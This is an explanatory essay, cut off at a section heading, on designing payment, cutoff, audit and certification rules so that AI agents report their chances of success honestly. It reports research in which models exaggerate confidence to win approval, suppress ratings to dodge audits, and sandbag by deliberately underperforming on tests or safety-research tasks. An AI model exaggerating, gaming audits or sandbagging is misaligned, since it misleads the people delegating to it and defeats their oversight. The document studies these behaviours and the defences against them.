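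It is still unclear how large approval values are in deployed systems. A developer who adds an accuracy reward during training sets its weight, but the pressure to win approval may also come from users' ratings or from how the developer chooses which version to release. Nobody expresses those pressures in units of Brier loss.

### Why the agent need not reason about any of this

Training can find the best exaggeration without the agent working it out. The expected Brier loss is lowest at the truthful report, so raising the report slightly barely increases the loss. Under the proportional rule with an approval value of 0.04, raising a truthful report by one percentage point adds 0.0001 to the expected loss and 0.0004 to the expected gain from approval. Training that favors higher payoffs will therefore push the report upward, whether or not the model represents anything like a plan to deceive.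 Selecting the highest-scoring versions of a model has the same effect, provided some of them exaggerate.

A sharp cutoff is harder to exploit by gradual adjustment. Suppose an agent has a 55% chance of success, the cutoff is 70%, and the agent values approval at 0.04. Reporting 60% lowers its expected accuracy score by 0.0025 without winning approval, while reporting 70% lowers the score by 0.0225 but gains the agent 0.04 from approval. If training tries only reports close to the truth, the agent may never discover that reporting 70% is better for it, in which case it stays honest.

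Reinforcement learning usually tries varied outputs, so some reports may land above the cutoff by chance. Lovén and colleagues prove that, under the Brier score, if reports vary around the truth in a symmetric bell-shaped pattern, training pushes them upward on average for any positive approval value. The proof requires the pattern to extend below 0 and above 1, but real reports can't. In one of their examples, where the variation is cut off at those limits, the push at the truthful report is zero at one approval value and downward at lower ones. The theorem gives a good reason to expect training to produce exaggeration, but doesn't guarantee it in every case.

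### How many outcomes it takes to notice

A principal who suspects exaggeration can compare the reports with the success rate. Lovén and colleagues prove that the number of outcomes she needs grows with 1/Δ², where Δ is the size of the exaggeration, unless the reports are close to 0 or 1. Their formula for a number that is certainly sufficient gives these results when she accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 5% risk of missing the exaggeration:

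| Exaggeration | Outcomes that suffice |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 150 |
| 10 points | 600 |
| 5 points | 2,400 |
| 2 points | 15,000 |

A better test might need fewer, but halving the exaggeration would still roughly quadruple the number. The smallest exaggerations are therefore the hardest to detect, although they also do the least harm. A report of 100% is much easier to check, since a single failure disproves it.

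A cutoff also produces a cluster of identical reports. In the earlier example with an approval value of 0.04, a fifth of all reports would be exactly 70%. Lovén and Tarkoma point out that honest reports of smoothly varying chances would not cluster like this. The engineer could notice the cluster without waiting for hundreds of outcomes, but she couldn't use it to decide which of those tasks to refuse. With a language model, she would also have to rule out a habit of giving round numbers.

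### The 540-configuration experiment

Lovén and colleagues tested the predictions with Qwen2.5-7B on 100 tasks in arithmetic, factual knowledge and programming. They generated 32 answers to each task in each of five runs, or 16,000 in all. A separate program, which had data on whether each answer was correct, then picked the answer with the highest payoff from each batch. The payoff was a bonus for clearing the cutoff minus the Brier loss.

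The experiments varied the number of answers the program could choose from (six values from 1 to 32), the approval value (0, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 or 4) and the cutoff (0.5, 0.7 or 0.9). Five runs of each combination gave 6 × 6 × 3 × 5 = 540 runs in total.

Lovén and colleagues calculated each report as the geometric mean of the model's word probabilities over the answer. They had first asked the model to state its confidence, but 93% of the selected answers came with a stated confidence of 100% and the rest with 95%.

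With no bonus for approval, choosing the best of 32 answers halved the average Brier loss, from about 0.55 to 0.27. Raising the approval value to 4 increased the loss by 0.11, undoing about two fifths of that improvement. Exaggeration rose with the approval value until that value reached 1, then leveled off.

The reports also clustered just above the cutoff, as the theory predicts. On the 72 tasks where the model's accuracy was below 70%, 19% of reports fell between 0.7 and 0.8 when the program had a single answer to choose from. With 32 answers and a bonus for approval, 66% did. Choosing at random from the 32 left the figure at 19%, so the clustering came from choosing answers for their payoff.

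Lovén and colleagues count a fifth prediction as confirmed, that exaggeration would be concentrated on tasks below the cutoff. But exaggeration was just as concentrated there when the program chose at random. The result is therefore little evidence that the model responds to incentives, and it probably reflects the model's ordinary overconfidence on hard tasks.

All five results also held in two other small open models, Gemma 2 9B and Yi 9B, so they are unlikely to depend on a peculiarity of Qwen. But none of the three models ever chose a report to win approval. The program did the optimizing, with access to the correct answers. The experiment therefore shows that selection for this payoff produces the predicted distortions, but not how strongly ordinary training would produce them.

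The experiment also provides little evidence about small stakes. Its lowest approval value above zero was 0.25, which at a cutoff of 0.7 makes exaggeration worthwhile for any agent with a true chance above 0.2. It did not test a value like 0.04, where the theory predicts that most agents below the cutoff would still tell the truth.

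## Payment and approval rules that make reports usable

An engineer who expects an agent to exaggerate its way over her cutoff can set the cutoff higher. She wants it just out of reach for an agent whose true chance of success is below 0.7. Under the Brier score, with an accuracy weight of 1, an agent at exactly 0.7 loses (x − 0.7)² by claiming x, and gains the approval value v if the claim wins it the task. Gain and loss are equal when the cutoff is

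p* + √v.

Lovén and Tarkoma call this figure the reserve. With an approval value of 0.04, it is 0.9.

An agent with a 65% chance of success would now have to exaggerate by 25 percentage points to be approved. It would lose 0.0625 to gain 0.04, so it reports 65% and the engineer refuses. An agent with a 75% chance loses only 0.0225 by claiming 90%, so it makes the claim and gets the task. Agents above 90% tell the truth. The engineer therefore approves exactly the agents whose chance of success is above 70%. If all values of p are equally likely, she averages 6.45 per task, the same as with truthful reports, compared with 6.25 if she had left the cutoff at 70%.

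The reports are still false. A fifth of them are exactly 90%, but the tasks they describe succeed only 80% of the time. Her decisions are right anyway, because she only needs to know whether an agent is above or below 0.7. Other people who use the number may need more than that, and Lovén and Tarkoma mention a clinician who reads a triage score, an insurer who sets a premium by the report, and a pool of forecasts, where averaging doesn't remove an exaggeration the forecasts share.

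To find the right cutoff, the engineer must know her own break-even chance, the scoring rule and the approval value, but not how common easy and hard tasks are. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that a suitable cutoff exists for every strictly proper score if the approval value is small enough, though its position varies. Under a logarithmic score, the same approval value would put the cutoff at about 0.82.

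Approval can also rise gradually instead of jumping at a cutoff. She could approve nothing below 80%, everything from 90% up, and a steadily rising share in between, and the same agents would still get her tasks. Lovén and Tarkoma show that this is the gentlest slope that sorts agents perfectly under the Brier score. With a well-chosen rule whose slope is 10% gentler, she would lose only about 0.0001 per task.

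Under the raised cutoff, a truthful agent with an 80% chance of success reports 80% and loses the task. If every agent were truthful, the engineer would average 6.25 with the higher cutoff and 6.45 with the lower one. She would lose the same 0.20 by keeping the lower cutoff when agents do exaggerate. The higher cutoff also depends on agents knowing their own chances. An agent that sincerely rates a 55% chance at 75% will exaggerate that to 90% and get the task.

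### When approval is worth too much

Reports can't exceed 100%, so the raised cutoff works only if v is at most (1 − p*)², which is 0.09 here. If the agent's only stake is its fee of 1, the engineer must charge it at least 11 for claiming 100% on a task that fails. The limit is tightest where failure does the most damage. It falls to 0.04 if damage from failed tasks raises her break-even chance to 0.8, and rises to 0.56 if she can catch failures cheaply and break even at 0.25. A logarithmic score has no such limit, because the penalty for a failed claim of 100% is infinite.

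Above the limit, Lovén and Tarkoma propose approving only reports of 100%, and only some of the time. If v = 0.16 and the engineer approves 56% of the reports of 100%, making that claim is worth 0.09 on average, so again only agents above 0.7 gain by exaggerating. The engineer averages 6.25. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that no rule that turns away every agent below p* does better.

But she may prefer to approve a few of those agents. If she approves every report of 100%, agents with chances as low as 60% report 100%, and she averages 6.40. When chances are spread evenly, partial approval is the better of these two rules only if the approval value is above about 0.3.

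### Canceling the gain from approval

Boutilier's payments remove the agent's motive to exaggerate. Each time the engineer approves, she charges the agent exactly what approval is worth to it. Only the accuracy score still depends on the report, so the agent does best by reporting truthfully. The engineer can leave the cutoff at 0.7 no matter how much the agent values approval.

Lovén and Tarkoma prove that every payment scheme under which truth is always the best report amounts to a proper score minus a charge equal to the approval value. They also prove that where a raised cutoff would work, the charge makes reports truthful without improving decisions. The charge is therefore useful mainly when approval is worth too much for a raised cutoff to work, or when somebody else relies on the reported number.

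She could instead pay the agent whenever she refuses a task, which creates the same incentives. But if the agent's stake is its fee of 1 and she refuses 70% of tasks, this costs her 0.7 per task, more than the 0.45 that truthful reports are worth to her. A flat subscription might be more practical, because the operator earns the same however many tasks she hands over. Her break-even chance would fall to 0.6, because she would pay no extra fee for another task. But the operator would still pay for the computing, so the agent could have a reason to under-report.

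Small errors in the charge matter a lot. Suppose approval is worth 0.05 to agents and the engineer charges 0.04. Agents still gain 0.01 from approval, which is enough to make them exaggerate by up to 10 points, and she loses 0.05 per task. She loses the same amount if she charges 0.01 too much, because agents with chances between 70% and 80% then report just under 70% to avoid the charge. If she had used a raised cutoff instead and made the same error about the value of approval, she would have lost less than 0.003.

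The raised cutoff is more forgiving because an agent with a 70% chance of success already has to exaggerate by 20 percentage points to reach 90%, and each further point is expensive.

### Charging an agent for the place it takes

When several agents compete, an exaggerated report can also take work from an agent that would have done it better. Zhou and colleagues add a charge for this in a scheme they call Audited Pivot Scoring. The mechanism has four parts:

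- A charge equal to the platform's benefit to the agent from winning a place, as in Boutilier's scheme.
- A displacement charge, which is the value the other agents lose because this one took part, calculated from their own reports. With a single place, the winner pays the highest rival report and the others pay nothing.
- A credit for the winner if its work succeeds.
- An accuracy score for every agent, whether or not it wins.

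The platform does not need to check every outcome for the last two. It checks each agent's work with a fixed probability and scales up the payments to compensate. If it checks 30% of outcomes, each checked outcome counts 3.33 times, so the average payment is the same as if it checked them all.

Suppose agents A and B compete for one place that is worth 1 to whichever gets it. A has a 60% chance of success and B truthfully reports 65%. The table gives A's average payoff if it tells the truth and if it claims 70%, with an accuracy score of 1 minus the Brier loss:

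| | A reports 60% and loses | A claims 70% and wins |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of winning | 0 | 1 |
| Charge that cancels the benefit | 0 | −1 |
| Displacement charge | 0 | −0.65 |
| Credit for success | 0 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy score | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Total | 0.76 | 0.70 |

The false claim costs A 0.06, including a 0.05 charge for displacing B, a better agent. Under Boutilier's scheme, A would lose only the other 0.01, which is for inaccuracy. The displacement charge works like the payment in a second-price auction, where the winner pays the runner-up's bid. A would gain from taking B's place only if it were more likely than B to succeed.

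This charge makes the most difference near the cutoff. A could have won by claiming 66%, which would have reduced its accuracy score by only 0.0036, but it would still have been charged 0.05 for displacing B. If the platform's estimate of the benefit of winning had been 0.02 too low, A would exaggerate under Boutilier's scheme but not under Audited Pivot Scoring.

The platform must still know, at least roughly, the benefit of winning, and it must be able to check losing agents. Checking them was easy in Zhou and colleagues' main experiment because every agent had already retrieved its material before it reported. An engineer choosing between coding agents would have to run some of the losing agents to check them.

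Agents can also defeat the scheme by working together, a problem that Zhou and colleagues leave open. If A reported 10% instead of 60%, B's displacement charge would fall by 0.5 and A's accuracy score would fall by 0.25, so an operator that owned both would gain 0.25 overall.

### What the displacement charge adds in practice

Zhou and colleagues tested both schemes on the language models from their selection experiment. Each model could see a table of the expected payoff from every possible report, but it made the final choice itself. In the results below, "score only" means that selection had a value and the platform did nothing to cancel it:

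| | Score only | Boutilier's compensation | Audited Pivot Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap between first and final confidence | 0.325 | 0.007 | 0.014 |
| Agents below the cutoff that crossed it | 75.3% | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| Queries with the same ranked selection as under first confidence | 0% | 92.5% | 85.5% |
| Reports that maximized expected payoff | 78.3% | 93.7% | 86.7% |

Canceling the benefit of winning produced nearly all of the effect. With the displacement charge, slightly fewer agents crossed the cutoff, but the right agents won in the right order less often, and the models picked the best-paying report less often.

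The case for the displacement charge rests mostly on simulations in which a program chose the reports. When the program calculated payoffs exactly, both schemes worked perfectly. When Zhou and colleagues added random errors to its calculations, the selection changed in 18.6% of cases under Boutilier's compensation and 11.2% under Audited Pivot Scoring, which adds the charge. When the platform misjudged the benefit of winning by 5%, the selection remained exactly right in about 15% of cases under Boutilier's compensation and still only 46.5% under Audited Pivot Scoring.

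A heavier accuracy weight can have a similar effect. When the calculated payoffs contained random errors, Boutilier's compensation became about as reliable once Zhou and colleagues multiplied its accuracy weight by eight. But this also multiplies the accuracy payments by eight and the variance they add by 64.

Checking fewer outcomes also makes payments more erratic. At a 10% checking rate in the retrieval experiment, the variance of payments was 15 times as high as under full checking, and in 54% of rounds the platform checked no outcomes. In theory this doesn't affect an agent that cares only about its average payoff, but an operator who needs steady income might object.

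### Trying every option some of the time

If an engineer scores only the option she picks, the agent has a reason to steer her toward whichever outcome is easiest to predict. According to Lovén and colleagues, Chen, Kash and others showed in 2014 that she can restore honest forecasts by randomizing approval so that every option has some chance, then dividing each score by the probability that she picked that option.

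In the earlier example, an engineer chooses between two ways to build a feature, one with a 60% chance of working and one with a 10% chance. She now uses the method the agent rates higher with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, then divides the agent's Brier loss on the method she used by the probability of choosing it. An honest agent has an expected loss of 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33, whichever method she favors. If the agent reports 5% for the better method, its expected loss rises to 0.63, so it no longer gains by steering her to the worse one.

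She uses a worse method one time in ten, which lowers her average payoff by 0.5. She could cut that loss to 0.05 by using the method one time in a hundred, but she would then have to multiply the score for those attempts by 100. An agent that honestly reported a 10% chance of the worse method working would lose 81 if it did work.

When the engineer is choosing whether to delegate at all, only delegation produces an outcome to score, so she must sometimes delegate after a low report. If the agent's chances of success are spread evenly and its reports are truthful, delegating 10% of the tasks she would otherwise refuse costs her about 0.25 per task, more than half of what the reports are worth. Running the agent on those tasks as a test and then doing the work herself would be cheaper, costing 0.07 in fees.

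Lovén and colleagues point out that this repair fails when the agent has a stake in the decision. If approval is worth 0.04 to the agent, raising its chance of approval from 10% to 100% is still worth 0.036. The agent would exaggerate by up to 19 points to gain that, compared with 20 if she never approved low reports. Random trials let her score the reports fairly, but she still needs a raised cutoff or a charge to deal with the agent's stake.

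### Asking an assessor with no stake

The engineer could instead take the forecast from a system that gains nothing if she delegates. Lovén and colleagues list this separation of roles as one of two ways to resolve the conflict between accuracy and approval. The engineer can then use any cutoff without giving that system a reason to exaggerate, and she doesn't need to know what approval is worth to the agent.

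The person delegating needs to know who pays the assessor and how. If the company that sells the agent also supplies the assessor, and releases whichever version of the assessor brings in more work, the assessor has the same stake in winning work as the agent. If she scores the assessor only on tasks she delegates, it has a reason to steer her toward predictable ones, so she should score it on a random sample of all tasks. The agent may also sway the assessor with a persuasive plan or a neat patch.

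An assessor with no motive to exaggerate can still be wrong, as the overconfident judges in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment were. The assessor also lacks any private information the agent has about itself, though *Strangers to Themselves* suggests that current models have little of it. A simple classifier trained on the agent's past results could therefore be a reasonable assessor if the new tasks resemble the old ones.

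### Why audits should not follow the reports

Concentrating a limited checking budget on the boldest claims can backfire for the engineer, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*. They studied models' reports about the reasons for their answers, not their competence. A model answers a question and rates, from 0 to 1, how much each part of the input influenced its answer. The checker then changes one part at a time and sees how often the answer changes.

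Even a truthful rating incurs some expected penalty, because the checker estimates each influence from only a few trials. For example, if changing a fact would alter the answer half the time, three trials can't produce a rate of exactly 50%. When the checker tests highly rated parts more often, the model can avoid that penalty by rating parts zero.

Zhang and colleagues wrote a program that calculated the best-paying report under each audit rule. When the chance of a check rose in proportion to the rating, the program reported 63.1% of the influences truthfully and set the rest to zero. When they added a bonus for each checked part rated above zero, the program exaggerated instead, giving ratings of about 0.39 to parts with no influence. When the chance of a check didn't depend on the ratings, every report was truthful.

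The choice of which parts to check may not need to be fully independent of the ratings. When Zhang and colleagues set aside 10% of the checks for parts picked without regard to the ratings, the program was truthful about 98% of the time. They got the same result with two other proper scores.

The 10% figure may not carry over to delegation, where the outcome of a task is usually a single success or failure. Suppose the engineer penalizes inaccuracy, has two tasks she could check, and runs the agent once on each task she checks. If the agent has a 90% chance of succeeding at each task, then by Zhang and colleagues' formula she must assign more than a tenth of her checks without regard to the reports for the agent to do better by telling the truth than by claiming no ability at all. If it has a 50% chance at each, she must assign more than half of them that way. An agent's results are least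 predictable when its chance of success is near 50%, so that is when it gains the most by avoiding a check.

### Whether models work out the rules

A payment rule affects a report only if something in the system responds to the rule. Zhang and colleagues offered five Qwen and DeepSeek models a menu of possible reports and told them how the checker would choose what to check. When the menu also listed the expected reward for each report, the models nearly always chose suppression under the proportional rule and the truthful report under the independent one. Given only the description of the rule, they chose the truthful report much less often.

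*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) found a similar gap between a rule and the behavior it should produce. The study put two models in an auction where bidding one's true value is always the best strategy. One model bid its true value in all 30 trials. The other usually came close but bid its exact value in only 3.3% of them. The item still went to the right bidder every time, but errors of that size could matter for an agent close to a cutoff.

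An engineer who relies on a payment rule should therefore state what each report would earn, as Zhou and colleagues did with their payoff tables. She should also be careful about crediting the rule when a model reports honestly, because the model may not have worked out how to profit from exaggeration and could learn to with more training or a clearer prompt.

### What it means to pay a model

In these experiments the payments were only numbers in a prompt. The models responded to them because training had inclined them to pursue a stated goal, and a differently trained model might have ignored the numbers.

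During training, the developer can reward accuracy and subtract a fixed amount whenever a report wins approval, and training will adjust the model to increase the total. Lovén and Tarkoma note that the developer can also give accuracy more weight relative to approval, which moves the raised cutoff closer to p* and shrinks the exaggeration without changing which requests the principal should grant. Incentives whose size nobody has set, such as those created by users' ratings, are harder to cancel.

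After deployment, the engineer usually can't pay the model. Lovén and Tarkoma observe that she also can't charge an agent that has no budget and whose rewards were settled in training. She can charge the operator, but that changes the reports only if the operator retrains the model, rewrites its instructions or replaces it.

Raising the cutoff requires no payment from the engineer, but it works only if the agent adapts to it. Suppose the developer trained the agent against a cutoff of 70%, so that agents with chances of success between 50% and 70% all learned to claim exactly 70%. If the engineer raises her cutoff to 90% and the model doesn't change, she refuses many good tasks and averages 6.25. She would do better with a cutoff just above 70%, which excludes the false claims but accepts the truthful reports above it. She would then average 6.45 until the operator retrained the model against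 the new cutoff.

### When the approval value is unknown

Lovén and Tarkoma's engineer knows how much the agent values approval relative to accuracy. A real one would have to estimate it, because the ratio comes from the agent's training. If she assumes 0.04 and sets her cutoff at 0.9, the result depends on the actual value as follows, again with all chances of success equally likely:

| Actual approval value | Lowest true chance that wins approval | Engineer's average payoff |
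|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 6.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.80 | 6.40 |
| 0.04 | 0.70 | 6.45 |
| 0.09 | 0.60 | 6.40 |
| 0.16 | 0.50 | 6.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 6.00 |

If her estimate is off by up to a factor of two in either direction, she loses less than 0.04 per task. She does better with the agent than without it until the actual value reaches 0.25, more than six times her estimate.

The cluster of reports at the cutoff can help her improve the estimate. If chances are spread evenly, tasks rated exactly 90% succeed at a rate of

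0.9 − √v/2,

which is 80% for an approval value of 0.04 and 70% for 0.16. About a hundred such tasks would usually be enough to tell those two values apart. The inference fails if the agent misjudges its own chances, because honest overconfidence lowers the success rate in the same way. To separate the two, she could ask for forecasts on similar tasks when nothing depends on the answer and compare their accuracy. An agent that recognized the exercise as a test of its honesty might still answer differently when the task was real.

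## Checking claims with tests, credentials and deposits

An engineer who doesn't know how much an agent values approval can look for evidence that doesn't depend on what the agent says about itself. The listings that advertise agents and tools contain little such evidence. Two open standards define what many of these listings contain. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in 2025, lets one agent pass work to another. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets an agent call outside tools through programs called servers. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* reports that the company's own directory has more than 950 MCP servers.

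An A2A agent publishes a file known as an agent card, and an MCP server supplies a description of each of its tools. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* and Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) give the current definitions:

| | A2A agent card | MCP tool description |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Name, description, and skills with keywords and sample requests | Name and description |
| How to use it | Addresses, accepted formats, login requirements | Structure of the input and, optionally, of the output |
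| Origin | Provider, version number, optional signature | None |
| Behavior | Optional features, such as progress updates | Optional hints, such as "read-only" |
| Success rate, supporting evidence, date of last test | None | None |

Google Cloud defines skills as behaviors the agent is "likely to succeed at", but the agent's card has no field for how likely. Agents read the list of skills when they decide where to send work, which makes the sample requests "closer to product copy than to documentation" (Ghumare, *A2A v1.0*, 2026). The model behind the agent is also hidden. A signature lets a client confirm that a card came from the web domain it claims (AGNTCY, *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control*, 2026), which is evidence of origin, not competence.

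The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets a client check the form of a result. If a server declares that its weather tool returns the temperature as a number, the client can reject a reply that contains a word instead, but it can't tell whether the number is right. Flags describing a tool's behavior give even less assurance, because a server can label a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway (Model Context Protocol, 2026). During the protocol's design, one of its creators asked what a client could do with a flag it couldn't trust. The designers compromised by calling every such flag a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it.

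The post also suggests asking whether a hint must be true to be useful. A display name is useful even from an untrusted source, since the worst outcome is a bad name, but a read-only label must be true because its purpose is to let the client skip a confirmation. A claimed success rate would also have to be true. An operator could add one to an agent card through the standard's extension mechanism, but without evidence it would still be cheap talk.

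### Why good agents might disappear

*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* argues that unverified listings will drive reliable agents out of the market. The title refers to George Akerlof's 1970 analysis of used cars. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones pay only an average price, so owners of good cars decline to sell. The average quality of the cars for sale then falls, and the price falls with it.

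Suppose half of the agents in a directory complete 90% of the engineer's tasks and half complete 60%, and the better ones cost their operators 0.2 more per task to run. The listings look alike. The average success rate is 75%, above her break-even rate of 70%, so she picks an agent at random and averages 6.5 per task. Every operator collects the same fee, so the operators of the better agents can save 0.2 per task by switching to the cheaper model. If they all switch, the success rate drops to 60% and she goes back to doing the work herself, so the operators lose their fees. No single operator could have prevented this by staying reliable.

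The paper's remedy is to make a false claim cost more than it gains. In its proof, any operator can obtain a credential at some cost. The credential separates reliable agents from unreliable ones if it costs the operator of an unreliable agent more than recognition is worth, and the operator of a reliable agent less. If the engineer hires only certified agents, recognition is worth the fee of 1 per task. A credential that costs 0.1 per task for a reliable agent and 1.2 for an unreliable one would work. If it cost only 0.8 for an unreliable agent, operators would buy it for their unreliable agents too.

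The paper's case is theoretical and includes no measurements of real directories. Its simulated market collapses within a few rounds, but the simulation uses invented success rates and no language model, so it only illustrates the proof. The argument for collapse also leaves out what customers learn from experience. An engineer who hires the same agent twenty times will have a fair idea of how good it is, which gives its operator some reason to keep it reliable.

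### Twenty trial tasks

She could get that experience before she commits herself, by giving the agent 20 trial tasks and hiring it only if it completes at least 16. If the trials are independent, its chance of passing is

Σ C(20, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(20 − k), for k from 16 to 20,

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which k trials succeed. The last column gives her average payoff per task if she hires the agent, compared with 6 for doing the work herself:

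| Agent's true chance of success | Chance of passing | Her payoff if she hires it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 96% | 8 |
| 0.8 | 63% | 7 |
| 0.7 | 24% | 6 |
| 0.6 | 5% | 5 |

The test separates the best agents from the worst, but it rejects more than a third of the agents with an 80% chance of success, which are worth hiring. With a pass mark of 14, she would accept 91% of those agents, but also 25% of the agents with a 60% chance. Agents close to the break-even chance are much harder to separate. She would need about 225 trials to tell an agent with a 75% chance from one with a 65% chance, with a 5% risk of error either way. She loses only 0.5 per task if she gets that choice wrong, so such a long test is rarely worthwhile.

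A test can also discourage weak agents from applying. Economists use the term screening for tests or contract terms that capable agents pass or accept and incapable ones don't. Suppose an agent's operator must pay 4 for the computing used in the test, and passing wins a contract worth 40. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each task can expect about 38 from the contract, so its operator should apply. An agent with a 60% chance can expect only 2, which is less than the test costs, so its operator does better not to apply. If the contract were worth 100, the weaker agent could expect about 5, and its operator would apply too.

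### When a test result misleads

These figures assume that the trial tasks resemble the real ones. In the engineer's original example, half of the tasks are easy for the agent (p = 0.9) and half are hard (p = 0.3). With ten of each in the test, the agent has a 2% chance of passing. If 18 of the 20 tasks are easy, its chance rises to 83%. An operator who supplies the tasks can therefore make an unsuitable agent pass without faking any result. A record of past work has the same weakness. Tomašev and colleagues note that an agent can build a good reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks.

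A test result, like a reputation, can also stay in use after the model it describes has been replaced. The version number on an A2A card offers little protection, because the operator writes it. If a 60% agent replaces a 90% one, the engineer's payoff drops from 8 to 5 per task until she notices. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* proposes that test results should expire after a fixed period and whenever the model changes. If the operator hides a change, the old result still expires, but only when the fixed period ends.

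An agent may also perform below its ability. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which leading models deliberately did worse on tests while remaining capable elsewhere. A coding agent that wants work has no reason to fail an entrance test, but it might pass and then hold back on jobs it doesn't want to do. For example, it might do worse work on tasks presented as safety research than on matched tasks presented differently, and a general coding test would not reveal the gap.

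Passing a test is stronger evidence of ability than failing is of inability, because an agent can fail on purpose but can't fake an ability it lacks unless it has seen the answers. Neither result guarantees that the agent will make an effort later. The engineer can improve the evidence by presenting trial tasks exactly as she presents real ones, and by occasionally mixing in a task she has already solved.

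### What testing costs

Trials don't show whether the agent will succeed at a particular task. In the original example, a thousand trials on a random mix of tasks would only confirm that the agent completes 60% of them, so the engineer would still do everything herself. Testing helps if she can sort her tasks by kind before work on them starts.

Suppose half of her tasks concern the website and half the database, and the agent is equally likely to find each kind easy or hard. Knowing which is which would be worth 1 per task to her, as much as a truthful report. To find out, she runs the agent on old tasks whose solutions she already has, pays the usual fee of 1 per run, and delegates only the kinds on which it passes:

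| Trials of each kind | Pass mark | Cost | Gain per later task | Net gain over 20 tasks | Over 100 tasks | Over 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.30 | 4 | 28 | 298 |
| 5 | 4 | 10 | 0.86 | 7 | 76 | 847 |
| 10 | 7 | 20 | 0.97 | −1 | 77 | 946 |
| 20 | 13 | 40 | 1.00 | −20 | 60 | 957 |

Five trials of each kind provide most of the value because the agent's two success rates are so far apart. A longer test is worthwhile only if she has hundreds of tasks to hand over. If grading each run also took effort worth 2, the test would cost three times as much, and even the five-trial version would lose money over 20 tasks.

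She could instead skip the forecast, delegate every task and check every result. If her check catches all failures and she then does those tasks herself, she averages 8.6 on easy tasks and 6.2 on hard ones, or 7.4 overall, before any deduction for checking. If she acts on an honest report without checking the work, she averages 7. She therefore does better with checks and no report as long as the deduction is less than 0.4 per task. With a deduction of up to 1.4, she still does better than without the agent. This works only if failures do no damage before she finds them and she doesn't rely on the agent's account of what it did.

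Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind build their delegation framework around checking. They propose that a principal should delegate a task only if she can verify the outcome, and should otherwise split it into pieces until she can verify each one. Software tests suit this approach well, but open-ended research is hard to divide into pieces that can be verified. They also describe a "complexity floor", below which a task is so short and routine that negotiating, contracting and verifying would cost more than the task is worth. In the running example, the engineer's total spending to replace a truthful report must be less than 1 per task.

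When the person delegating a task can't inspect the work herself, the framework by Tomašev and colleagues offers outside auditors, cryptographic proofs and votes among several agents. A cryptographic proof can establish that a certain program ran correctly on a certain input. That is enough to verify a calculation, but proving that a language model ran as specified doesn't prove that the patch it wrote works. Votes are unreliable when the voters make the same mistakes, as the models in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment often did. Tomašev and colleagues report no trial of their framework.

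### Evidence that an operator can withhold

An independent certifier can test an agent once and share the result with thousands of customers, which makes a long test affordable. If the operator can show or withhold the result but can't forge it, customers also learn something when the operator withholds it. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each explained why in a 1981 paper.

Suppose customers pay more for an agent the better they believe it to be. If every operator kept its score private, customers would assume that each agent was average, so the operator of the best agent would gain by showing its score. Customers would then assume that each remaining agent was average for the remaining group, so the operator of the next-best agent would gain by showing its score too. This continues until only the operator of the worst agent has nothing to gain by showing its score. Operators don't need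 to be ordered to disclose their scores, because customers would assume that an agent with a hidden score was the worst.

The engineer only decides whether to hire, so operators are under less pressure to show their agents' scores. If half of the agents have a 90% chance of success and half have a 30% chance, she refuses any agent without a score, so operators of the good agents will show the scores. But if 80% of the agents are good, the average chance of success is 78%, and she would hire an agent without seeing a score. Operators of good agents then gain nothing by showing one. She averages 6.8 per task, but could get 7.6 by announcing that she will hire only agents with a verified score of 90%.

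Silence is also ambiguous when a good agent may have no score to show, perhaps because it is new or no certifier tests its kind of work. Suppose again that 80% of agents are good, and that some agents, good and bad alike, have never taken the test. The engineer can't tell the untested good agents from the bad agents that are hiding their scores. If at least half of all agents are untested, the silent group still succeeds at least 70% of the time on average. The engineer therefore has no reason to turn that group away, and bad agents can go undetected by withholding their scores.

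Much as the customers are suspicious of silence, a client should assume under Model Context Protocol that a tool without hints can make destructive changes. Model Context Protocol acknowledges, however, that many servers supply no hints and that clients vary in how strictly they apply this rule, so a missing hint is weak evidence of danger. Grossman and Milgrom's reasoning also depends on evidence that a bad agent can't produce. Hints don't meet that requirement, because they are unverified and a bad server can supply any it likes.

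Operators can mislead customers with genuine results by showing only the good ones. An agent with a 60% chance of success on each task has a 5% chance of passing the 20-task test, but if it takes the test ten times, it has a 41% chance of passing at least once. A certificate therefore needs to include the number of attempts, or the certifier has to publish failures as well as passes.

### Who checks the certifier

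A certifier that depends on operators for its income has a reason to grade generously. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* suggests treating the certifier as a notary instead of a judge. The certifier would publish a signed record of the test, with enough detail for anyone to rerun it, in a log that nobody can alter. This is modeled on Certificate Transparency, a public log of the certificates used to verify websites' identities. That log makes misconduct by the companies that issue certificates easier to detect, though it doesn't make them honest.

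If a test is published, an operator can train its agent on the tasks. Keeping the test secret avoids this, but customers then have to trust the certifier's result. A certifier could use new tasks each time and publish them afterwards, though it would have to keep writing more. The paper acknowledges that a public log exposes invented results but not a biased choice of tasks, and that collusion between an operator and a certifier can be profitable until customers have seen enough failures.

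Customers can eventually judge a certifier by results. If agents certified at 90% keep completing only 70% of their tasks, customers can discount the certifier's other certificates. The paper adds that a certifier could put up a deposit that it would lose if someone repeated a test and found the score inflated. A customer who trusts no certifier can still run her own trials, at the costs in the table above.

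Tomašev and colleagues propose that customers act as certifiers. After checking a task, a customer would issue a signed receipt with the date and the specification that the agent met. Each receipt would cover a particular kind of work, so an agent's record would be a portfolio instead of a single score. The engineer could look for receipts from tasks like hers, which reduces the problem of agents building reputations on easy work. She would still have to check who issued them, since an operator could set up customers that it controls.

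### When a signal becomes cheap

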